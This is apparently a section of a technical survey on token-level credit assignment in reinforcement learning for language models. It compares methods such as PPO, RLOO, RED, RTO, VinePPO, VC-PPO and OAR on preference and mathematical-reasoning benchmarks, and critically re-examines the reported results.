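PPO performed better in other experiments. In *RED*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-7B with both PPO and RLOO on TL;DR and on Nectar, a question-answering dataset with ranked responses. On Nectar, the average reward score rose from −1.85 to 1.46 with PPO and to −0.08 with RLOO. On TL;DR, the scores were 0.218 with PPO and 0.202 with RLOO.

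Li and colleagues suggest that PPO's clipping made its updates more stable and that RLOO depended on how good and varied its samples were, but they did not test either explanation. On Nectar, PPO raised the score more than RLOO did, but GPT-4's comparisons did not clearly show that PPO answered questions better. GPT-4 chose PPO's answers over the starting model's in 33.5% of cases and the starting model's in 31.5%, while for RLOO the figures were 36% and 30.5%.

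Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to instructions, PPO had a length-corrected win rate of 19.5%, compared with 17.4% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult user requests, the style-corrected win rates were 16.2% for PPO and 13.2% for DPO. In contrast, DPO had beaten PPO by 30 points with Llama in *Back to Basics*. PPO was also not the strongest baseline in *DPO Meets PPO*, where SimPO, a relative of DPO, won 25.5% on AlpacaEval 2.

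These results cast doubt on any general ranking of the optimisers. They also fit the view that PPO's performance depends on how well its value network trains, which would explain why PPO can beat RLOO in one set-up and collapse to 16-token replies in another.

### Dividing the score of an existing reward model

Token rewards can improve training either by adding information that the score for the whole response lacks or only by dividing the same score more usefully. Fine-Grained RLHF, a method from Wu, Hu and colleagues, adds information. Li and colleagues say it rewards short stretches of text but needs laborious human labelling, and Zhong and colleagues say it combines separate rewards for different goals. Better results from such a method could come from the new labels, so they do not show that the optimiser had been dividing the old score badly.

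*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces attention-based credit (ABC), which divides an ordinary reward model's score among the reply's tokens using only the attention weights that the model already computes. In a transformer, these weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the representation of a later one. ABC takes the weights that the reward model's last layer gives to the reply's tokens when it computes the score, averages them over the layer's attention heads, and rescales them to add up to 1. It then divides the score in proportion to these weights. If a reply scores 0.9 and its three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they receive 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18.

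Chan and colleagues argue that the method cannot change which policy is best. This is true when it fully replaces the final reward, because every reply keeps the same total. Their more general proof treats the method as reward shaping, with the final score multiplied by the attention weights so far as the shaping function. A shaping function must depend only on the text so far, but the final score also depends on text the model has not written yet, unless the model always completes a given opening in the same way. During training, it samples its completions at random.

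This matters for individual updates, because PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onward. Suppose the last token decides whether a reply scores 1 or 0 but always gets 10% of the attention. Choosing correctly then raises that token's reward by 0.1, while the other 0.9 goes to earlier tokens and is left out of the last token's update. Even with unlimited samples, the last token gets a tenth of the credit it should. The best policy is unchanged, but training may approach it less directly or stop before reaching it.

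Chan and colleagues report that ABC made training faster and more stable in three settings, including dialogue. But when Li and colleagues tested ABC, it lowered the average reward score in all six of their comparisons. With LLaMA3 on Nectar, the score ended at 2.48, just below the model's score before reinforcement learning. They suggest that attention weights do not capture what determines the reward model's score. Because they were comparing ABC with their own rival method, an independent replication would be more convincing.

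RED, the method of Li and colleagues, runs the reward model on every partial reply and gives each token the change in score:

$$\tilde r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{<t}).$$

In their example, a user asks whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse and the reply starts with "Yes". If the reward model's output rose from 0.1 to 0.5 at that word (invented numbers), "Yes" would get a reward of 0.4. The token rewards add up to the final score minus the prompt's score, which the policy cannot influence. The score of a partial reply is also fixed before the next token is chosen, so this is genuine reward shaping. At λ = 1 it acts as an additional baseline and leaves the average update unchanged, but at lower values of λ it can change a token's credit. However, the reward model was trained only on finished replies, so its score for a partial reply may not predict the final score well.

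Li and colleagues added RED to PPO on two datasets and three base models. The last two columns give each method's win rate minus its loss rate against the starting model, in percentage points, as judged by GPT-4.

| Data and base model | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, PPO with RED | Wins minus losses, PPO | Wins minus losses, PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA | 1.455 | 3.475 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
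| Nectar, LLaMA3 | 3.965 | 5.625 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Nectar, Qwen2.5 | 4.155 | 4.504 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.222 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA3 | 1.883 | 1.986 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 | 0.623 | 1.668 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

RED raised the reward score every time, as better credit assignment should, but GPT-4's judgments are less consistent. The win and loss percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 comparisons per method and a standard error of 8 to 10 points for each difference between PPO and RED. The gain of 37 points with LLaMA on Nectar is far too large to be due to chance, the gains of 18 and 13 points on TL;DR are suggestive, and the other three differences are negligible. With LLaMA3 on Nectar, the reward score rose by 1.66, but GPT-4's judgments showed almost no improvement.

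The results for RLOO are harder to interpret. Standard RLOO adds up the rewards in a reply before comparing it with other replies to the same prompt. RED subtracts the same prompt score from every total, which cancels out in the comparison and leaves the advantages unchanged. Li and colleagues nevertheless report an improvement from −0.079 to 0.253 on Nectar, and from 0.202 to 0.205 on TL;DR. Either their RLOO handles token rewards differently or the changes come from ordinary variation between runs.

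Another experiment with RED tested how precisely the reward has to be divided among tokens. It added random noise to each token's reward, with the same standard deviation as the rewards, and adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total unchanged. PPO with these noisy rewards still beat PPO with a single reward. This shows that rough credit can be useful, but about half of the variation in the token rewards still came from RED. Purely random weights would be a stricter control, and experiments on mathematical reasoning have used them.

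On a dataset with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harm, using RED with RLOO and LLaMA raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but lowered the share of safe replies from 44% to 37%. In this case, RED made optimisation more effective but did not correct a reward that combined the two goals badly.

### Token rewards from a DPO model

In Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), Zhong and colleagues take token-level credit from a trained DPO policy. They first train a model with DPO on the preference data. During PPO, they reward each token with the DPO model's log-ratio for that token, multiplied by a small constant. They also add an ordinary reward model's score at the last token, which helps to prevent extremely long or short replies, and apply the usual KL penalty to every token.

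With Llama-3-8B, RTO had a length-controlled win rate of 27.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.5% for PPO. On Arena-Hard, its style-controlled win rate was 20.3%, compared with 16.2% for PPO. The two methods differed in the reward itself as well as in how it was distributed across tokens. PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while RTO combined the DPO model with a 1-billion-parameter reward model. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained further versions to separate the effects of these two differences.

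| Version | Total reward, apart from the KL penalty | Where the reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Large reward model | Last token | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| DDPO | DPO log-ratios and small reward model | Last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| Semi-RTO | DPO log-ratios and small reward model | End of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO | DPO log-ratios and small reward model | Every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
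| RS-PPO | Small reward model | Every token | 27.5 | 19.2 |

DDPO, Semi-RTO and RTO give any reply the same total reward and differ only in when they give it. Results improved as the reward was divided more finely, with a gain of 5.9 points on one benchmark and 7.2 on the other between the coarsest and finest divisions. The combined reward alone gave no clear advantage, since DDPO beat PPO on AlpacaEval 2 but lost to it on Arena-Hard.

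RS-PPO uses the DPO log-ratios only to move reward between tokens. It subtracts their sum at the last token, so the total reward equals the small reward model's score, and it still does about as well as RTO. Zhong and colleagues do not include the ideal comparison, which would be PPO with the same small reward model and its whole score on the last token. But unless the smaller reward model was much more accurate than the one used for PPO, most of the eight-point lead over PPO on AlpacaEval 2 must come from how the reward is distributed across tokens.

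This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that implicit credit assignment gives up some performance on human preference data. The log-ratios of the tokens written so far depend only on existing text, so using them to redistribute reward would leave the average update unchanged at λ = 1. The gain probably comes from less noise, or from better credit assignment at a lower λ, and not from a better objective. The result also strengthens Rafailov and colleagues' qualitative finding that DPO learns something about individual tokens from judgements of whole replies, because the log-ratios improved training here.

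Zhong and colleagues also report that RTO matched PPO on AlpacaEval 2 with about an eighth of the data, and that it kept improving with more data after PPO had levelled off. RTO needs a DPO training run first, but they argue that the total computation is similar to that of standard RLHF because RTO can use a much smaller value network and reward model.

The theoretical argument for RTO's token rewards suggests a much larger benefit. Suppose an expert model gives its most likely response a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$, where $A$ is the number of possible tokens. A learner given only the expert's log-probability for each whole response of length $H$ may have to try all $A^H$ responses to find the most likely one. If it is given the log-probability of every token, it needs at most $A^{\xi+1}$ attempts. With two possible tokens, a length of 20 and $\xi = 3$, that is at most 16 attempts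 instead of up to about a million. However, the proof gives the learner an expert's log-probability for every token, while RTO has only estimates from a DPO model trained on whole responses. The proof also assumes that a learner with whole-response scores cannot generalise from one response to another, but language models do.

### Rewards for short segments

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), Yin, Yang and colleagues argue that single tokens are too small to reward. Tokenisers often split words, and the value of a fragment such as "Brit" depends on what follows. The researchers start a new segment wherever the fine-tuned model is uncertain about the next token, which produces segments of up to about 20 tokens.

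Their reward model scores each segment of a response. They train it on about 700,000 comparisons of whole responses, applying the Bradley–Terry formula to each response's average segment score. How credit is divided among the segments therefore depends on how the network generalises across responses. During PPO, they split each segment's reward equally among its tokens.

Yin and colleagues compared this with rewards for whole responses, sentences and tokens, training a separate reward model for each. The table gives results for Phi3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. The last two rows combine the reward model for one unit with the distribution for another.

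| Reward model | Where PPO applies the reward | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | Characters per AlpacaEval reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, starting model | Not applicable | 18.9 | 25.1 | 1,473 |
| Whole response | Whole response | 27.1 | 31.3 | 2,164 |
| Sentence | Sentence | 25.6 | 32.8 | 2,626 |
| Token | Token | 27.8 | 27.2 | 1,940 |
| Segment | Segment | 31.1 | 34.0 | 2,257 |
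| Segment | Whole response | 27.2 | 30.9 | 2,079 |
| Whole response | Segment | 14.4 | 11.1 | 691 |

When the segment model scored only whole responses, the result was about the same as with an ordinary reward model, so learning segment scores had not made it better at evaluating complete replies. Applying the same model's scores segment by segment added 3.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.1 on Arena-Hard, which suggests that the gain came from distributing the reward across segments. The comparison does not fully isolate this effect, because the objective changed too. PPO received the average of the segment scores for whole responses, but their sum after an adjustment for position for segments.

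The run that used an ordinary reward model to score segments ended far below the starting model, with replies less than half as long. Yin and colleagues conclude that segment rewards need a reward model trained for them. But RED also applies an ordinary reward model to partial text, and it improved the reward score in every PPO run on Nectar and TL;DR. RED uses changes in the score, so its total reward hardly depends on the number of tokens. If the failed run instead added up raw scores, negative scores would have lowered the total reward with every additional segment and trained the model to stop early, which is consistent with the short replies.

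Yin and colleagues also tried two models that had received only supervised fine-tuning, Phi3.1-mini and Llama-3-8B. On Arena-Hard, segment rewards beat whole-response rewards by 9.0 points with Phi3.1-mini and 11.7 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 2.7 with Phi3-mini. On AlpacaEval 2, the gains were 6.8 points with Phi3.1-mini, 3.9 with Llama-3-8B and 4.0 with Phi3-mini. Token rewards also beat whole-response rewards on both benchmarks with the two additional models, but not on Arena-Hard with Phi3-mini.

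Segment rewards required careful scaling. Early and late segments have rewards with different averages and spreads, so Yin and colleagues fitted a correction that depends on position. Without any correction, Phi3-mini's AlpacaEval 2 result fell from 31.1% to 19.6%. Two simpler corrections gave 17.3% and 20.3%. All three results are well below the 27.1% from ordinary whole-response rewards. The way a segment's reward was spread over its tokens also mattered. Placing it all on one token gave 26.0%, and repeating it on every token gave 26.3%. Poor scaling of finer rewards can therefore easily lower performance by more than better credit assignment would raise it.

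### Language-model judges and reply length

*Back to Basics*, RED, RTO and the segment experiments all use language models to judge quality. *Back to Basics* acknowledges not checking its GPT-4 win rates against human preferences. This is a serious omission in research on human feedback, particularly since Li and colleagues found that their reward models and GPT-4 often disagreed.

Judges' preference for long replies can distort these comparisons, because the way reward is divided also affects reply length. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, sentence rewards scored 32.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and whole-response rewards scored 29.1%. After correction for length, sentence rewards fell behind, with 25.6% to 27.1%, because their replies were a fifth longer. *Back to Basics* reports no such correction, although its Llama models differed in average reply length by a factor of six. RTO's lead over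 PPO holds with and without corrections for length and style.

The reward score avoids this problem when the only question is how well an optimiser raises that score. On that measure, RED's gains over PPO favour explicit token rewards. It is unknown whether people would notice the difference in the replies. The models in these experiments also had at most 8 billion parameters, and the newest were Llama 3, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models developers now train.

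## Measurements of what value networks learn

*GRPO-λ* (2025) points out that all the benefits of PPO's value network depend on the network being reasonably accurate. In the preference experiments, replacing its predictions with a running average made little difference, but nobody compared the predictions with true values. Researchers have since made that comparison for mathematical reasoning, where a program can check as many answers as needed.

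An accurate value network can provide a better baseline, and it can also improve the credit given to individual tokens. Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of solving a problem until a mistake lowers the chance to 0.05, and its final answer is wrong. At λ = 1, the network acts as a baseline. Every token up to and including the mistake gets −0.6, and every later token gets −0.05. The later tokens get little blame, but the sound reasoning before the mistake gets as much as the mistake itself. At λ = 0, the mistake gets −0.55, the last token gets −0.05 and all the others get 0. Predictions made after a token affect its credit only when λ is below 1, so knowing a method's λ helps to determine whether its gains came from a better baseline or from better token credit.

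### Sampled continuations as a reference

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on grade-school problems from GSM8K and competition-level problems from MATH. Responses could be up to 1,024 tokens long, and a program marked each final answer right or wrong.

The researchers estimated the true value of a partial solution by having the current policy complete it 256 times and taking the proportion of correct answers. The standard error of this estimate is largest, about 0.03, when the chance of success is 50%. They did this after each reasoning step, usually a line, sentence or clause, and compared the results with the value network's predictions.

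By a standard check, the network was well trained. With $v_i$ for the true values, $\bar v$ for their mean and $\hat v_i$ for the predictions, the explained variance is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i (v_i - \hat v_i)^2}{\sum_i (v_i - \bar v)^2}.$$

It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a network that always predicts the mean. In these runs it was between 0.7 and 0.9.

More detailed measurements were much less favourable; the results given here are for the 7B model on MATH. The proportion of predictions within 0.05 of the reference value started low and rose to only 65%. The network often rated nearly hopeless partial solutions as good, and vice versa. Its errors grew as the solution progressed. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the network memorised familiar openings but could not generalise to the more varied text that followed.

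They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the network ranked the step with the highest reference value first. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected by chance.

A value network can have high explained variance and still rank steps at near chance if it has mainly learned which problems are easy. Suppose the average chance of success is 0.9 for half the problems and 0.1 for the other half, which gives a variance of 0.16 between problems. If values within solutions vary around those averages with a variance of 0.04, a network that predicts only the problem's average explains 80% of the total variance. But it would give all five candidate steps the same prediction, so it could not rank them. The growing error also fits this explanation, because a solution's chance of success can move further from the problem's average as the solution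 progresses.

### Replacing the network with samples

VinePPO replaces the value network's predictions with success rates estimated from smaller samples of the same kind. The policy normally completes the solution nine times from the start of each reasoning step and nine times from its end, and every token in the step gets the change in success rate as its advantage. The policy does not train on these completions.

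One problem gives $f(x) = 2x-3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5-4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. The model set $x$ to 4 when it should have set $f(x)$ to 4. That step had an advantage of −0.6, and the steps after it had an advantage of 0, although the final answer was wrong. Most steps in MATH solutions had an advantage close to zero, so uniform credit would have applied most of its updates to text that made little or no difference.

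Nine continuations give only a rough estimate. In another example, two routine steps in adding fractions were scored −0.3 and 0.4. A single unluckily low estimate for the text between them would produce this pattern. VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the reference 70–90% of the time, but they can only be multiples of 1/9, and no multiple of 1/9 is that close to 0.5. The accurate estimates must therefore have come mostly from points where the model nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. VinePPO still identified the best of five next steps far more reliably than the value network did.

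VinePPO had the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO, RLOO and two methods without reinforcement learning. Its lead was larger on MATH than on GSM8K. It also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy. The table compares its speed with PPO's on MATH.

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per training step, PPO | 80 | 312 |
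| Seconds per training step, VinePPO | 380 | 583 |
| Reduction in steps needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Reduction in time needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 3.0-fold | 1.51-fold |

For the 7B model, the reported time saving matches the one calculated from the step times and the number of steps. For the 1.1B model, the same calculation gives a speedup of 1.9 times rather than the reported 3.0, so the size of that saving is less certain. Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned the settings for PPO and reused them for VinePPO, which puts their own method at a disadvantage.

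The VinePPO paper says that its comparison with PPO isolates the effect of credit assignment. Only the advantage estimate differs between the two methods, but it differs in two ways. PPO used its value network only as a baseline, because a search over λ from 0.95 to 1 favoured 1. VinePPO uses sampled values both before and after a step, which improves the baseline and also removes most of the variance from the text generated after that step. Using the sampled values only as a baseline, with λ still at 1, would separate the two effects.

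In the comparison with GRPO and RLOO, all methods trained on 64 responses per problem, but VinePPO generated many more continuations to estimate values. This also weakens the comparison, because the same computation could have gone to larger groups or more training for GRPO.

### The cost of sampling and the re-feeding objection

If a response has $n$ steps of equal length, sampling $K$ continuations before each step generates as much text as about $K(n+1)/2$ complete responses. For ten steps and nine continuations, that is about 50 responses for every one used in training. VinePPO's training steps took less than five times as long as PPO's because current software generates many continuations quickly in parallel. But the amount of extra text grows steeply with response length. With nine continuations per step, a 23,000-token response with 200 steps would need about 21 million extra tokens.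 Sampling at fewer points takes less compute but assigns credit more coarsely, as in the segment-level methods for mathematical reasoning.

For a 7B model, VinePPO saves the 112 GB of memory that the value network and its optimiser would take up.

VinePPO restarts the policy by feeding the partial solution back in as text. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) tested whether this restores the model's state from when it first generated that text. A model stores intermediate results for every token as it generates. When it processes the text again, the software may add the same numbers in a different order, so rounding makes the results slightly different.

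Matteson studied tokens in GSM8K solutions where the model had been nearly undecided between two options. In the main test, he sampled four continuations after the chosen token and four after the runner-up, and used the difference in success rate as the token's credit. He did this twice from the stored state and once from re-fed text, with the same random seeds each time. Among tokens with a non-zero estimate in at least one run, the re-fed estimate differed in sign from the first stored-state estimate in 33.8% of cases, counting zero as a separate sign. The two stored-state estimates differed in sign in 15.1%. Across six configurations and three models, re-feeding added 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement.

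Most of the changes were to or from zero. In the main test, credit switched between positive and negative in 3.9% of cases with re-feeding and 1.1% without. The average shift of −0.011 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Matteson used software that always performs the calculations in the same order, all 395 tokens he tested had identical estimates in all three runs. He discloses that he develops a tool for saving a model's exact state, though he recommends the fixed-order software first.

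The objection therefore matters little for VinePPO, because its continuations are random anyway and re-feeding seems to add noise without biasing the average. The 256-sample reference values should be even less affected. The problem is more serious for researchers who identify individual "critical" tokens from a few continuations. When Matteson selected tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction, 68% of the tokens selected in either the re-fed or the stored-state run were selected in both, compared with 84% for two stored-state runs. Zhang recommends repeating nominally identical branches to measure this noise.

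### Open-Reasoner-Zero: the network as a baseline

A value network that cannot rank steps may still be a useful baseline. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 models using ordinary PPO with λ and the discount both set to 1, a right-or-wrong score and no KL penalty. They initialised the value network from the base model with a random output layer and updated it 12 times for each policy update.

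Setting λ to 1 keeps the final score from shrinking over long responses, in both the tokens' credit and the value network's training targets. Accuracy and response length rose steadily, and the 32B model outperformed DeepSeek's R1-Zero version of the same base model on three benchmarks using a tenth of the training steps.

It also means that any benefit from the value network in these runs came from a better baseline. The size of that benefit is unclear. Each update used 64 responses to each of 128 problems, and the average of 64 responses is already a good baseline for a problem. The comparison with R1-Zero also involves different data and training settings, and a count of training steps doesn't account for the number of responses in each step.

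Direct comparisons of PPO and GRPO at λ = 1 have given mixed results. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, the Logic-RL project found PPO significantly better than GRPO. In a smaller test, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) trained a 3B model on arithmetic puzzles for 250 steps and got almost equal scores, 0.567 with PPO and 0.575 with GRPO.

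### VC-PPO and VAPO: repairing the predictions

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, wanted to use PPO with a λ below 1 on long reasoning problems. When they trained a 32B Qwen2.5 model with the common λ of 0.95, its responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They traced this to two faults in the value network.

The first problem came from initialising the value network with a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. Used as a value network, it predicts higher scores as the text gets longer, regardless of its quality. GAE counts each rise as credit, and the early tokens received the most undeserved credit. Yuan and colleagues fixed this by training the value network on responses from a frozen policy before starting reinforcement learning.

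The second fault was in the network's training targets. At λ = 0.95, the final score hardly affected the targets for most of a long response, so the network learned mainly from its own predictions. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for these targets and kept a lower λ for the policy's advantages. They call the combined method VC-PPO.

With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, PPO reached 5.6% accuracy on AIME problems, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. The next experiment kept the repaired value network and varied only the policy's λ.

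| λ for the policy | AIME, % correct | GPQA science questions, % correct | Codeforces programming problems, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 29.4 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

This is the best evidence here that a value network can provide useful token credit. At λ = 1, where the network was only a baseline, VC-PPO did worse on AIME than GRPO, so its lead at lower λ depended on using predictions made after each token. At λ = 0.99, a token 1,000 places before the end gets less than a ten-thousandth of the final prediction error, so its credit comes almost entirely from changes in the network's predictions over the next few hundred tokens. If those changes had been meaningless, VC-PPO would probably not have beaten GRPO. AIME has only 30 problems a year, but λ = 1 also gave the worst results on the other two tests.

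However, *Back to Basics* and Kazemnejad and colleagues both found λ = 1 best. The two faults that Yuan and colleagues repaired do not explain VinePPO's measurements. VinePPO's value network was trained on the actual final score, and there was no reward model to initialise it from because a program did the scoring. Yuan and colleagues used a much larger model and trained its value network in advance, and either difference might have improved the predictions. They judged the repair mainly by the policy's accuracy, so it is unknown how well their network would rank five possible next steps.

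*VAPO* (2025), from the same company, ByteDance, keeps both repairs and adjusts the policy's λ to the length $l$ of each response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.05, λ would be 0.98 for a 1,000-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token response. A fixed λ of 0.95 mostly counts prediction changes over the next 20 tokens, however long the response is. VAPO's rule makes that span a fixed proportion of the response, 5% in this example. This improves the trade-off between noise and reliance on the value network, but does not make the network's predictions more accurate.

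VAPO reached 60.4% on AIME 2024 with the 32B Qwen2.5 base model, more than 10 points above DAPO, which has no value network. VAPO uses DAPO's loss averaging and its change to clipping, so these don't explain the lead. But VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct responses, which makes the lead weaker evidence for token-level credit than the λ comparison in VC-PPO. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), a theoretical critique, still lists value-function accuracy as an open problem.

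### CompPO: a critic built into the policy

*Let Credit Follow Computation* (Shi, Kang and Zhu, 2026) addresses another fault that standard value networks may have, which is representing the text poorly for the predictions they have to make. Its method, CompPO, adds a small value predictor that reuses the policy's internal activations. CompPO also varies the discount from token to token, passing back more of the later value where the policy's attention is concentrated on a few earlier tokens.

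They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with five random seeds and tested the two changes separately. GRPO reached 53.8% in the same setting.

| Discount | Value network | Explained variance | Final accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.61 | Standard | −0.15 | 52.6 |
| Varies with attention | Standard | −0.08 | 55.2 |
| Fixed at 0.61 | Reuses policy activations | 0.45 | 56.4 |
| Varies with attention | Reuses policy activations | 0.52 | 61.4 |

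The gain comes from how credit differs between tokens, because discounts this low make a token's advantage depend mainly on how predictions change over the next few tokens. Randomly reassigning the discounts among the tokens lowered final accuracy to 58.7%, which suggests that it matters which discount each token gets.

It is much less clear that this credit is accurate. The discount in CompPO cannot exceed about 0.8, so less than a billionth of the final score reaches a token 100 places before the end, and responses could be 16,000 tokens long. For most of a response, the network's targets therefore consist of its own later predictions. The explained variance measures agreement with those targets, whereas VinePPO measured agreement with the actual chance of success. The negative figures for the standard network also come from heavily discounted training, so they are weak evidence about PPO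 with a discount of 1.

### Why dropping a poor network costs little

GRPO and RLOO have no value network and instead estimate a problem's difficulty from the other responses in the group. If a value network has learned which problems are easy but not which steps are good, these methods lose little by removing it. *VinePPO* suggests in its summary for general readers that this may be why methods without step-by-step evaluation do so well.

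Those methods may therefore have matched or beaten a PPO that lacked accurate token credit, so their success does not show that such credit is worthless. VC-PPO's results at different values of λ suggest that better predictions can be worth using even in long responses. VinePPO tests this more directly. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained the 1.1B model with one, three and nine continuations per estimate, which changed only how noisy the credit was. Accuracy improved with each increase on both datasets, and on MATH the extra sampling also shortened overall training time.

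## Controlled experiments on mathematical reasoning

Mathematics is a good place to measure how much explicit credit assignment improves on giving every token the same credit, because the outcome reward is nearly always right when a program checks the answer. If a finer-grained reward does better, the improvement cannot come simply from correcting errors in the outcome reward.

### Early comparisons of outcome and process supervision

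Researchers often cite OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) as evidence for step-by-step feedback. It compared two reward models on competition problems from MATH, one trained on whether the final answer was correct and the other on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps. Each reward model chose one solution from many sampled for each problem. The model trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 78% of problems, and the model trained on final answers did so for 72%. The experiment did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so it shows that step labels produce a better judge of finished solutions, but not that a policy needs step rewards to learn.

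*DeepSeekMath* trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model using GRPO, both with one score per solution and with a score for each step. The step scores gave higher accuracy on GSM8K and MATH. However, they came from a separate reward model, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from finer credit assignment, different information in the scores, or both.

### Random weights as a control

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* keeps the checked answer as the only reward and changes how GRPO divides it. The method, OAR, gives more credit to tokens that strongly affect the model's final answer. In its more accurate version, OAR-P, a program replaces one token of a finished solution with a padding token, leaves the rest of the text as it was, and measures how far the model's probabilities for the answer move:

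$$I_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{answer}} \,\|\, P_{\text{answer}}^{(t\text{ masked})}\big).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. OAR-G, the version that needs less compute, approximates this influence for all tokens with a single backward pass.

The program then rescales the influences to run from 0 to 1 within each response and turns them into weights. Tokens below a threshold get less weight than a token at the threshold, and tokens above it get more, up to three times as much. The program then scales the weights so that they average 1. For example, with a threshold of 0.4, four tokens with rescaled influences of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 get weights of 0, 0.44, 0.89 and 2.67. If the response has an advantage of 1, these weights are also the tokens' advantages, whereas GRPO would give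 each token an advantage of 1.

The most informative comparison is with a run that gave each token a random weight between 0 and 1. If uneven credit helped for some incidental reason, random weights should help too. The table gives averages recomputed from the individual benchmark scores. For the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, the paper reports an average of 45.2, but the individual scores average 40.3.

| Token weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
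|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40.3 | 42.8 | 21.1 |
| Uniform, as in GRPO | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Entropy bonus | 52.5 | 57.9 | 49.0 |
| OAR-G | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR-P | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

The averages for the two 7B models combine ordinary accuracy on five benchmarks with, for three of them, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. The results are almost the same for ordinary accuracy alone, with OAR-P ahead of uniform credit by 2.1 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 2.0 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

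Random weights did no better than uniform ones, so OAR's gain must depend at least partly on which tokens get the credit. The gain is also comparatively small, since uniform credit alone accounts for 82%, 87% and 93% of the total improvement from the untrained model to OAR-P on the three models. Some of that improvement may only be the model learning to put its answer in the required format.

The random weights in the control are unrelated to the tokens, so they add noise without changing the direction of the average update. Weights spread evenly between 0 and 1 increase the noise variance relative to the signal by about a third, which is roughly equivalent to discarding a quarter of the responses. The random weighting lowered scores by between 0 and 0.5 points, so noise of that size was evidently not what limited these runs.

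A stricter control would have shuffled OAR's own weights among the tokens of each response, because the random weights had a different spread and the spread strongly affects accuracy. In tests of OAR-G on Qwen2.5-7B, a low threshold gave 78.1% on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, against 75.8% for uniform credit. A high threshold, which concentrates credit on fewer tokens, gave 74.2%. Suppressing unimportant tokens without boosting important ones gave 70.1%. Boosting without suppressing made training unstable and gave 61.3%. A badly chosen rule therefore lost up to 14.5 points relative to uniform credit, far more than the 2.3 points the best rule gained. Yin and colleagues found the same with segment rewards on preference data.

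These results include no repeat runs, so the two-point gains are less certain than their consistency suggests. Scores from five GRPO runs by Shi and colleagues, described below, had a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points on 500 problems. If OAR's runs varied as much, a single two-point difference would be about twice its standard error. OAR did better on all three models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though the models share a family and a training set.

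### Influence and credit

OAR measures how much a token affected the answer, not how much it helped. In a wrong solution, a sound step that the answer depends on can be as influential as the mistake, and OAR would then penalise both heavily. In a correct solution, OAR can strongly reinforce an error that the model later repaired. True advantages would differ in sign within each of these solutions, but OAR's weights are never negative, so they can scale a penalty or reward but not change its sign.

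The weights also break the proof that uniform credit is correct on average, because it relies on the pushes towards the possible next tokens cancelling. Suppose "therefore" and "so" are equally likely and make no difference to success, but masking "therefore" changes the answer probabilities more, so it gets a larger weight. After a promising first half, responses score above the average for the problem, so both words usually get positive advantages. The pushes would cancel if the weights were equal, but the larger weight on "therefore" makes the model drift towards that word. OAR's results suggest that the reduction in noise outweighed any such bias, at least in these runs.

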